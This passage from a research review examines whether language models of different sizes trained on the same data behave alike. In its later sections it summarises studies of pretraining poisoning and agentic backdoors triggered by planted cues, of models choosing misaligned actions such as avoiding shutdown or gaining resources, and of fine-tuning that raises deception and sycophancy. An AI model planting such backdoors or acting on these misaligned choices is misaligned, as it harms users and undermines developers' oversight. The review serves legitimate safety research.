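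The researchers changed one part of training at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve or on a new one. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from their own models of up to about 420 million parameters and some from public ones. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially. Model size, context length, learning rate, weight decay and learning-rate schedule had almost no effect. The curve changed only slightly when they replaced Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

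In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the tokenizer had a moderate effect, second to that of data. The effect became minor in the final version, which measures loss per byte of text to allow a fair comparison between tokenizers that split text into pieces of different lengths. One group of public models still did not fit the expected curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this may be because those models use the same weights for reading and predicting tokens.

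Their point-by-point comparison of Llama and Mamba shows roughly how large these effects are. The table gives the average loss on the test tasks after about 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages filtered for educational value, and this version of the Pile excludes copyrighted text.

| Pretraining corpus | Llama, 417M | Mamba, 421M | Llama, 365M | Mamba, 368M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
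| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.18 |
| The Pile | 4.68 | 4.70 | 5.02 | 4.93 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 | 4.92 | 4.97 |

The larger Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 had the same average validation loss, 3.58, but their test losses differed by 0.74. Changing the architecture never changed test loss by more than 0.18. However, models trained on the Pile and on C4 differed by at most 0.10, which is less than the gap between Llama and Mamba on FineWeb-Edu. The large effect of data in this table therefore comes mainly from choosing educational pages, and several of the tests consist of exam questions. Training on two broad corpora may produce much more similar models.

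Size can still matter even though it does not move the curve, because a larger model usually gets further along it and some curves are steep. Two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu, with 417 million and 365 million parameters, had almost equal losses on FineWeb-Edu itself, at 2.90 and 2.98. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the larger model had a loss of 2.24 and the smaller one 3.52.

This also helps reconcile the paper with Wang and colleagues' findings about the learning rate. The learning rate can affect how low a model's loss gets, and so how recipes rank, without changing the relationship between validation loss and test loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to the same loss will have similar test losses, whatever their size or architecture. They leave open whether such models also behave alike.

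### Similar models from different corpora

These experiments show that training data can affect models of different sizes in the same way. They don't show that two models which resemble each other must have shared training data, and work by Michaelov and colleagues gives reason to doubt that inference. They followed 1,418 checkpoints. The Pythia models had trained on the Pile, and the other models, including 18 that the researchers trained themselves, had trained on OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus. The researchers recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of English words in sentences that none of the models had seen in training.

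They then predicted these probabilities from the three quantities described earlier: word frequency, 5-gram probability (fit with the four preceding words) and closeness in meaning. The models went through the same phases on both corpora. Their predictions first came to reflect word frequency. The influence of frequency then fell while that of the 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off.

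The three quantities explained the most variance in the first phase, when models do little more than predict common words. Their share peaked at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model, and then fell, most of all for the largest Pythia models. Apart from the first steps of training, it never dropped below half. It hardly changed when the researchers took the word counts from the corpus that a model had *not* trained on. Much of what these models have in common therefore comes from statistics that any large body of English text would supply.

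Models of different sizes followed the pattern to different degrees. Smaller models continued to rely more on plain word frequency, while larger ones moved further towards the longer word sequences. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier, but the reverse was true of the two sizes trained on OpenWebText.

The 18 new models covered three architectures with six seeds each and read the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, their word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures. Because all 18 trained on one corpus, these results cannot show how much lower the correlation would have been between models trained on different text, and so how much the shared data contributed. The regressions do not settle this either, because they do not show whether models trained on the same corpus agree about the part that the three quantities leave unexplained.

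Sizes may also learn from the same corpus at different times. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied six Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens of the deduplicated Pile. They defined the contribution of a training step as the amount by which it brings the weights closer to their final values:

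contribution = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_(t+1)‖²

Here θ_t stands for the weights before the step, θ_(t+1) for the weights after it, and θ* for the weights at the end of training. A negative value means the step moved the model away from its final weights. The researchers used saved checkpoints to estimate each training example's share of the contribution.

Text that is hard to predict contributed most in the middle of training in models of 410 million parameters and more, but only towards the end in the two smallest models. Scientific and technical text showed a similar delay. In the larger models, it was common among the least useful examples in the first half of training and less common later, while in the two smallest its share of those examples was still growing when training stopped. The changes were also weaker in larger models. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through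 the same phases more slowly. If so, a small and a large model that finish training on the same corpus are at different stages of learning, and some differences between them would be due to that rather than to a lasting effect of size.

They acknowledge limits to their measure, which tracks distances between weights and doesn't directly measure behaviour. They could compare their estimates with exact values only for the smallest model, where the correlation rose from 0.62 early in training to 0.95 late. The examples that contributed most also showed no single trend across the six sizes.

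### What loss can and cannot show about behaviour

Loss is a good measure of what a model has learned to expect from text. If a training corpus is full of Markdown or legal prose, loss on suitable test passages will show it. But loss measures values poorly, because few parts of a text reveal them.

Suppose that one token in a million answers a certain moral question, and that the training text is evenly split between "yes" and "no". One model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The models favour opposite answers, but both have the same excess loss at that token, 0.51 nats, which adds about half a millionth of a nat to each model's average loss.

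Test losses are equally poor evidence of shared mistakes. In the tests that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used, the loss depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, so two models that each give it 0.4 have the same loss even if they put most of the rest on different wrong answers. Style is also hard to infer from loss, since a model may be able to predict several styles and still favour one when it writes. The 150-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models, for example, learned the same answer formats from the same pretraining mixture but came to prefer different ones under reinforcement learning.

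A more direct test measures a leaning itself in models trained on different recipes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for social stereotypes with the 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide. They used two benchmarks of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In a typical pair, one sentence might call the people of a country lazy and the other call them diligent. The score is essentially the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, so 50% means no overall leaning.

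The 25 recipes produced largely similar patterns across types of bias. On StereoSet, the model trained on the corpus Dolma scored 60.97%, the one trained on DCLM scored 61.92%, and a mixture with 75% DCLM scored 63.49%, higher than either. If the score depended only on the data, and in a simple way, the mixture would probably score between the two. Quality filtering raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Both changes are smaller than the 3.94-point range across ten runs of a smaller model with different seeds on the same benchmark. Removing Reddit posts had a more consistent effect on the gender scores, bringing them closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions.

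Data may still matter for stereotypes despite this result. Yahia and colleagues found that models tend to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words occur together more often in the training corpus, and such associations are probably common in all large web corpora. But if 25 recipes lead to much the same biases, finding the same biases in two sizes of one version is weak evidence that their particular recipe is responsible. By contrast, changing the corpus could shift test losses a great deal.

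Measurements of a base model do not always predict what its assistant will do. They predicted results on the stereotype benchmarks fairly well in the OLMo 2 models, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, because the overall score stayed roughly stable through post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found a different pattern with its own measure of bias in Olmo-3-7B, a later model from the same family. The proportion of bias was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and 51.5% at the end of post-training. One component, which the paper calls deep bias, was mostly present from the start and rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, while the rest grew at every later stage. The preference for harmless tasks in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* is a more extreme case, since base models of nearly every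 size showed no sign of it.

The hypothesis could be tested more fully with existing models. Yahia and colleagues scored only the largest DataDecide models, but the collection includes 13 smaller sizes for every recipe. Scoring the largest few of these on the same sentence pairs would show whether a recipe has the same effect on bias for each pair at 150 million parameters as at a billion. Comparing the three seeds per recipe would help separate that effect from chance, although the second and third runs of the smaller models stopped a quarter of the way through training.

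## Behaviour traced to known items in the data

A correlation between a corpus and a model's behaviour may have causes other than the corpus itself. An experimenter can test whether particular documents cause a behaviour by training two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes those documents. Repeating the test at several sizes shows whether the documents affect small and large models in the same way. Such experiments can show that data is able to produce a shared trait, but not that it produced the traits that released models share.

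### The same few hundred documents at four sizes

The largest experiment of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning, which means planting documents in the training data to give a model a behaviour its developer doesn't want. Here the behaviour was to write gibberish after a particular phrase and normally otherwise. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through the text. At the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of ordinary text. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each combination.

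They measured the effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises sharply when text turns into nonsense. They treated a rise of 50 as a noticeable effect. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text also made little difference.

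Whether the influence of pages in the training data depends on their number or their share matters for the hypothesis, because models of different sizes may be trained on different amounts of text. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, was trained on seven times as much text as the smallest. If every size were trained on the same 300 pages about an obscure subject, those pages would make up a seven times smaller share of the largest model's text than of the smallest model's. Their influence would fade in the larger models if it depended on share, but all sizes could pick up the same trait if it depends on number.

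However, a larger training set may also contain more pages of the same kind. If a small model is trained on 100 of them and a large model on 700, the large model may be the only one that gets enough to learn the trait. So if the number of pages needed is nearly constant across model sizes, models trained on the same rare documents should behave similarly, but models trained on different amounts of the same mixture may not.

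The result is also a real example of a trait that would barely show up in average loss. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Even if learning them lowered the loss on each token by 5 nats, the 13-billion-parameter model's average training loss would fall by only about 0.000008 nats. So two corpora could be almost identical by any overall measure and still produce models with different quirks.

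Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of documents when they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a different planted behaviour, switching from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of documents is not the only factor, because further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour in the Pythia experiment.

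### A planted preference

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one of two competing companies, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, which is closer to a value or an opinion than gibberish after a fixed phrase. They pretrained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then tested how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the difference in this rate, in percentage points, from a model of the same size trained without the planted text.

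| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest share, base models of every size shifted by about the same amount. At the lowest share, the effect grew nearly fourfold with size. Larger models were trained on more text, so the same share gave them more planted tokens, and the number of planted tokens explains much of the pattern. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points at a share of 0.01%, or about 260,000 planted tokens. The 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points at 0.001%, or about 284,000 planted tokens. With ten times as many planted tokens, the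 two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The shifts in each pair were close even though the planted text's share differed tenfold. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding, using a different behaviour and smaller models.

### When size or dilution matters

The rule does not hold for everything a model can learn from a few documents. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. Models trained on the larger corpus memorized less from the same number of copies. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter ones and needed fewer copies. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the insertions only in the first quarter of its run had not retained them by the end.

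Part of the disagreement may come from what the models had to learn. All the planted documents in the gibberish experiment taught one simple rule, and nothing in ordinary text contradicted it. A biography contains many separate details, which may interfere with similar details about other people. The gibberish effect was also far above its threshold, so a moderate loss of strength would be hard to see. If a developer trains larger models on more text, dilution will weaken their memory of rare passages while their size strengthens it, so the two effects may partly cancel.

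*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that models abruptly began to learn synthetic biographies mixed into other text once they passed a certain size. The frequency needed for learning followed a power law in model size. Small and large models trained on the same documents can therefore differ sharply in what they retain.

Size also affects how much damage bad text does to ordinary word prediction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, fitted this damage with the formula

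Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the share of corrupted text, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are fitted numbers. Both numbers rose with model size, and they also changed during the training of a single model. A given share of corrupted text thus has no fixed effect across sizes, even when the researchers know exactly what they added.

### What remains after post-training

Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples. The preference had been almost equally strong in all the base models, but after fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The difference between the two largest may mean little, since each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, but the overall decline is clear.

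Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a harmful action that models were meant to take only in response to a cue. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same share of planted text, then gave them all clean post-training. Afterwards, the smallest model took the action on 13.1% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. With another cue, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Models trained without the planted text never took the action.

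A prompt counts towards these rates if the action appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of producing it, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt and 13.1% to about 0.4%. The largest model was therefore much more likely than the smallest to show the behaviour, but it may not have shown it in most of its replies.

The two experiments' results may differ because fine-tuning on conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions about companies but rarely changes its response to an unusual cue. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly. Together, the experiments show that planted behaviours can become more or less alike across model sizes after identical post-training.

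Hu and colleagues' base models also showed little of the behaviour, because they had not yet learned the format of the conversations used in the test. The behaviour emerged after fine-tuning on examples that contained no planted text, so here post-training brought out something the models had learned in pretraining. The tilt towards harmless tasks may have arisen in the same way, but this has not been established.

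### Documents about AI itself

Developers are more interested in whether ordinary writing about AI affects a model's values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. One model trained on the ordinary corpus, and another trained without most of the natural discussion of AI. The researchers added synthetic documents to the data for the other two. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the tokens.

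The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The misaligned action would serve goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, against the intentions of the AI's developers or users. The researchers had generated documents about similar scenarios for 2,671 questions, but not for another 1,503, which were based on textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models.

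| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar drop on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than answers to particular scenarios. The rise from 45% to 51% is much weaker evidence, because each condition had only one training run and the effect did not extend to the textbook questions. The effects are unlikely to come mainly from traits of the language models that wrote the added documents, although such traits can pass through text on any subject. The same models wrote both the good and the bad examples, which had very different effects.

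Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on example answers and then on preferences. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on examples of well-behaved AI then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on the ordinary corpus. The model pretrained on text about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often afterwards. Post-training can therefore reverse the effect of pretraining data as well as weaken it.

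The researchers tested only one model size, so their results cannot show whether smaller or larger models would learn the same things from these documents. They did not repeat the runs with other seeds, and they say it is unknown how such interventions scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some evidence about scale from removing data. Filtering selected tokens out of pretraining suppressed unwanted capabilities more effectively as models grew, but this finding does not cover the values models express.

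### The same fine-tuning data in different models

Researchers can also test a known cause by fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect medical advice, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that it occurs across model families and sizes. However, the rates of harmful answers are hard to compare between studies because the datasets, test questions and scoring differ.

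Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the bad answers were responsible, not fine-tuning as such. The researchers then measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

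Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, gives a shift of 0.25, because it is a quarter of the possible 80-point increase. The table shows the average shift across the datasets for four of the eight behaviours, in models from two families.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
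| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.262 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two Gemma 3 models have almost the same overall shift, but only the larger one became noticeably more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Across all eight behaviours, the shifts of the two Gemma 3 models differ by 0.03 on average and those of the two Qwen3 models by 0.05, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 between a Gemma 3 model and a Qwen3 model. Models of the same version are therefore somewhat more alike, but mainly because of their shifts in deception. Without that behaviour, the four models do not clearly group this way.

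The shifts differed more between versions than between sizes. Gemma 4 shifted much less than either Gemma 3 model, and Qwen3.8 hardly shifted at all. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8's unusual architecture may explain its small shift, because their fine-tuning method reached the attention components of only 16 of its 64 layers.

Size and susceptibility had no clear relation across the eight models. Mistral AI's 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 had the largest overall shift, at 0.565, followed by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, at 0.306. Since the fine-tuning data were the same, these differences must come from the models' earlier training, their architecture or chance. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, and with only one fine-tuning seed per combination, small differences mean little.

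### Strings that the training text left out

Text can be missing from training data by accident, and outsiders can detect some of these omissions. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from a different sample of text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's sample, such as a username from an online forum, may become a single token but rarely appear in the model's training text, so the model has little chance to learn what the token means. If a user's prompt contains it, the model may fail to repeat it or may reply with something unrelated. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens.

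Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found rarely trained tokens by examining embeddings, the lists of numbers through which a model represents each token. Training on text that contains a token changes its embedding, so rare tokens can be recognised from their embeddings. In OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, Land and Bartolo's measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred. They then confirmed suspect tokens with prompts that should make a model very likely to repeat the token, checking whether its probability stayed below 1%.

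Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer suggest that the training text determines which of the tokenizer's tokens end up under-trained and cause trouble. GPT-NeoX and Pythia use a tokenizer built from the Pile, the corpus on which both models trained, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia. OLMo uses essentially the same tokenizer but trained on other text, and it had 178. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2, which has the same tokenizer.

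If the sizes of a version share a tokenizer and training data, they should have many of the same under-trained tokens. The counts support this only loosely. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters and 462 at 70 billion, but 3,161 in Gemma at 2 billion and 800 at 7 billion. Even equal counts would not show that the same tokens were under-trained.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, compared the glitch tokens found in different models. The chat versions of Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters shared 33.56% of their glitch tokens, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shared 65.04%. However, they classed a token as a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. A small model may fail to count the letters in a string it has seen many times, so part of the low overlap probably reflects weaker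 ability rather than missing data.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models made it possible to look for such tokens in models whose weights are not public. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, their tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* identified about 936 tokens with very small embeddings, which probably never occurred in training. Most were reserved markers and fragments of characters. Other tokens had large embeddings but still caused odd output. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word, GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word for "people".

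In the same analysis, three sizes of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models tried to translate about 50 unusual Chinese tokens, many from gambling and adult websites. All five models failed on some tokens and all five succeeded on others, as one would expect if they had similar gaps in their training text. But many tokens were recognised by only some of the models, and the full GPT-5 recognised more than the two smaller versions. With four attempts per token and no access to the training data, the test cannot distinguish tokens that a small model never saw from those it saw too rarely to learn.

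## Training again on the same data with a different random seed

If a corpus determines a behaviour, a second model trained on it should show the same behaviour. Researchers can test this by repeating a training run on the same text with a new seed. Any behaviour that changes between the runs must depend on something besides the data. If a behaviour stays the same, it may come from the data, or from the architecture or training method, which the second run also repeats.

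The test matters for comparisons of size because two sizes of one version normally come from separate runs, unless a developer builds the small model from the larger model's weights. Using the same seed for both runs does not link them, because the starting weights it produces at two different sizes bear no meaningful relation to each other (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*). If two models of equal size differ in some behaviour after separate training runs on the same text, that text gives little reason to expect separately trained small and large models to share it.

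### Many solutions that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that all do about equally well on new data of the kind they trained on. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in a similar way. Both (2, 8) and (5, 5) satisfy it, but x − y is −6 for the first pair and 0 for the second, and the equation gives no way to choose between them. Many sets of weights can likewise fit a corpus equally well but give different responses to prompts that the corpus rarely covers. Chance helps determine which set a training run ends with.

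D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with flaws that the data make unavoidable. If skewed data cause a mistake, two models trained identically except for the random seed should both make it. If only one does, the data did not determine whether a model would make that mistake.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started from one pretrained copy of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer varied. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions, and they all got the same 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences that swap subject and object, where they had to recognise, for example, that "the judge thanked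 the actor" does not imply "the actor thanked the judge".

Those 100 models shared their pretrained weights, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the pretraining seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of a larger BERT on the same text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times. When the models rated how similar two sentences are, their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also measured how closely each model's associations between jobs and gender followed US employment figures, and those correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

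They also tested the five pretrained copies on StereoSet, without fine-tuning. The copies' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a related result for gender bias in interpreting pronouns, where average scores for different pretraining seeds had a spread of 0.11, compared with an expected 0.05 if the seed made no difference. A new seed can therefore change how often a behaviour occurs as well as its profile.

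### Repeated runs of Pythia

Pythia models, unlike BERT, write text as current language models do. The main resource for such models is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It adds 45 new Pythia models trained on the Pile, using nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original models, this gives ten runs per size.

Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was mostly consistent between seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, where the training loss suddenly jumped and accuracy ended unusually far from the average for that size. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) also found stable averages for small models trained with three seeds per condition and tested on grammar. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but the gap was at least 0.160 in a tenth of cases.

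Individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues compared them using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ between seeds settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, two models with that κ give the same answer on 62.5% of questions. So these models had similar rates of correct answers but only moderately similar profiles. Some of the disagreement may come from questions where a small model finds several options almost equally probable, so that a slight change in its weights changes the answer. Since every run used the Pile, the comparison can't be used to estimate how much lower κ would be for models trained on different corpora.

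Agreement was higher early in training, peaking at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had barely begun to give sensible answers. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models had the same incorrect default answer at that point. High agreement between models does not always mean that they have learned the same thing.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks the KL divergence between seeds through training, using five of the runs at each size. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context. Their loss kept falling during this period, so they were all getting better at predicting the training text, but in different ways. Runs of the larger models then slowly converged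 again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

The runs agreed best on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they ended further apart than before training. We would expect this from the theory, since rare words contribute little to average loss. Average distances can therefore make runs look more alike than they are on unusual subjects. The distance of 0.1 bits per byte that Kishino and colleagues measured between Pythia seeds is small by most standards. For comparison, storing the weights of another set of models at 8-bit precision shifted predictions by a median of 0.44 bits per byte.

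Evidence from larger models is sparse. In an abstract for a 2026 meeting of the American Physical Society, Smith, Reddy and Schwab describe models with 1.7 billion parameters that differ only in their starting weights, the order of the data or the subset of data they trained on. The models had different output distributions but became more similar during training. The abstract gives no figures, so it does not show whether a new subset of data makes models differ more than a new seed does.

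### Telling runs apart by their writing

The wording of models' outputs gives the data hypothesis stronger support. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had base models continue the openings of web pages, then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. The table shows the classifier's accuracy. Because the comparisons involve different numbers of models, the last column shows accuracy rescaled so that 0% matches random guessing and 100% is perfect.

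| Models to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seeds, same data and size | 46.1% | 33.3% | 19% |
| Three sizes, same data | 55.6% | 33.3% | 33% |
| Six families, similar size | 85.0% | 16.7% | 82% |

Models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens were harder to tell apart than models from different families, and only somewhat easier to tell apart than three models of one size trained with different seeds. We would expect this if data largely determined how a base model writes. But the six families also differed in architecture, tokenizer and training settings, so the result in the last row can't be attributed to data alone. The learning rate alone had some effect, since the classifier reached 49.4% on three models that differed only in learning rate.

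Suzuki and colleagues also extended training to 1 trillion tokens. As training continued, the classifier became worse at telling the runs apart, both when they differed in starting weights and when they differed in data order. Developers often train small models on more tokens than this, so the seed may affect the ordinary prose of released models less than it did in the shorter experiments.

### Skills that only some runs learn

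Chance can determine whether a model learns a skill at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten Pythia runs at each of the five sizes on continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, although others of the same size, trained on the same data, did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at different times. The skill appeared suddenly, when the model developed the attention patterns needed for copying. When the researchers transferred those patterns into a checkpoint from just before that moment, it gained most of the skill.

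Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in the Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer with 80 different seeds, then trained the models further on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. The models with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around the level of guessing or above. A developer who trains each size once might therefore see a difference between sizes that would disappear with another seed.

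Other behaviours recur in every run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a stage of training at which Pythia models score below chance on a test in which one name appears twice. The dip occurred in all nine 160-million-parameter runs tested, whether the researchers had changed the whole seed, only the data order or only the starting weights. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7% but varied between runs, with 14.7% in one and 36.3% in another. Because all nine runs share a corpus and an architecture, either could be the reason the dip recurs.

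### Refusals: how often and where

Unlike these experiments, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of a new seed and a new data recipe on an assistant's behaviour, specifically its refusals. The study took DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter base models, three for each of the 25 recipes, and gave each one the same safety training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models.

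Each model responded 20 times to every prompt in a shared test set, and a judge model marked the refusals. A model's profile is its frequency of refusal on each prompt. Chang and colleagues correlated the profiles of pairs of models and corrected for the noise that comes from having only 20 responses per prompt. The average correlations were:

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Drop from the row above |
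|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | |
| The same recipe, but different runs | 0.811 | 0.173 |
| Neither recipe nor run | 0.779 | 0.032 |

The correlation between two models' profiles was 0.984 when they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same recipe, and 0.779 when their recipes also differed. The first drop (0.173) was 5.4 times as large as the second (0.032). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one profile that we could predict from the other. In these three cases that share is about 97%, 66% and 61%, so sharing a recipe adds about 5 percentage points for models from separate runs.

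The 61% that remains without a shared recipe is unsurprising, because all 150 models have the same architecture and learned to refuse from the same examples. Some prompts probably lead almost any such model to refuse. Several of the recipes also overlap, so more distinct corpora might produce a larger second drop.

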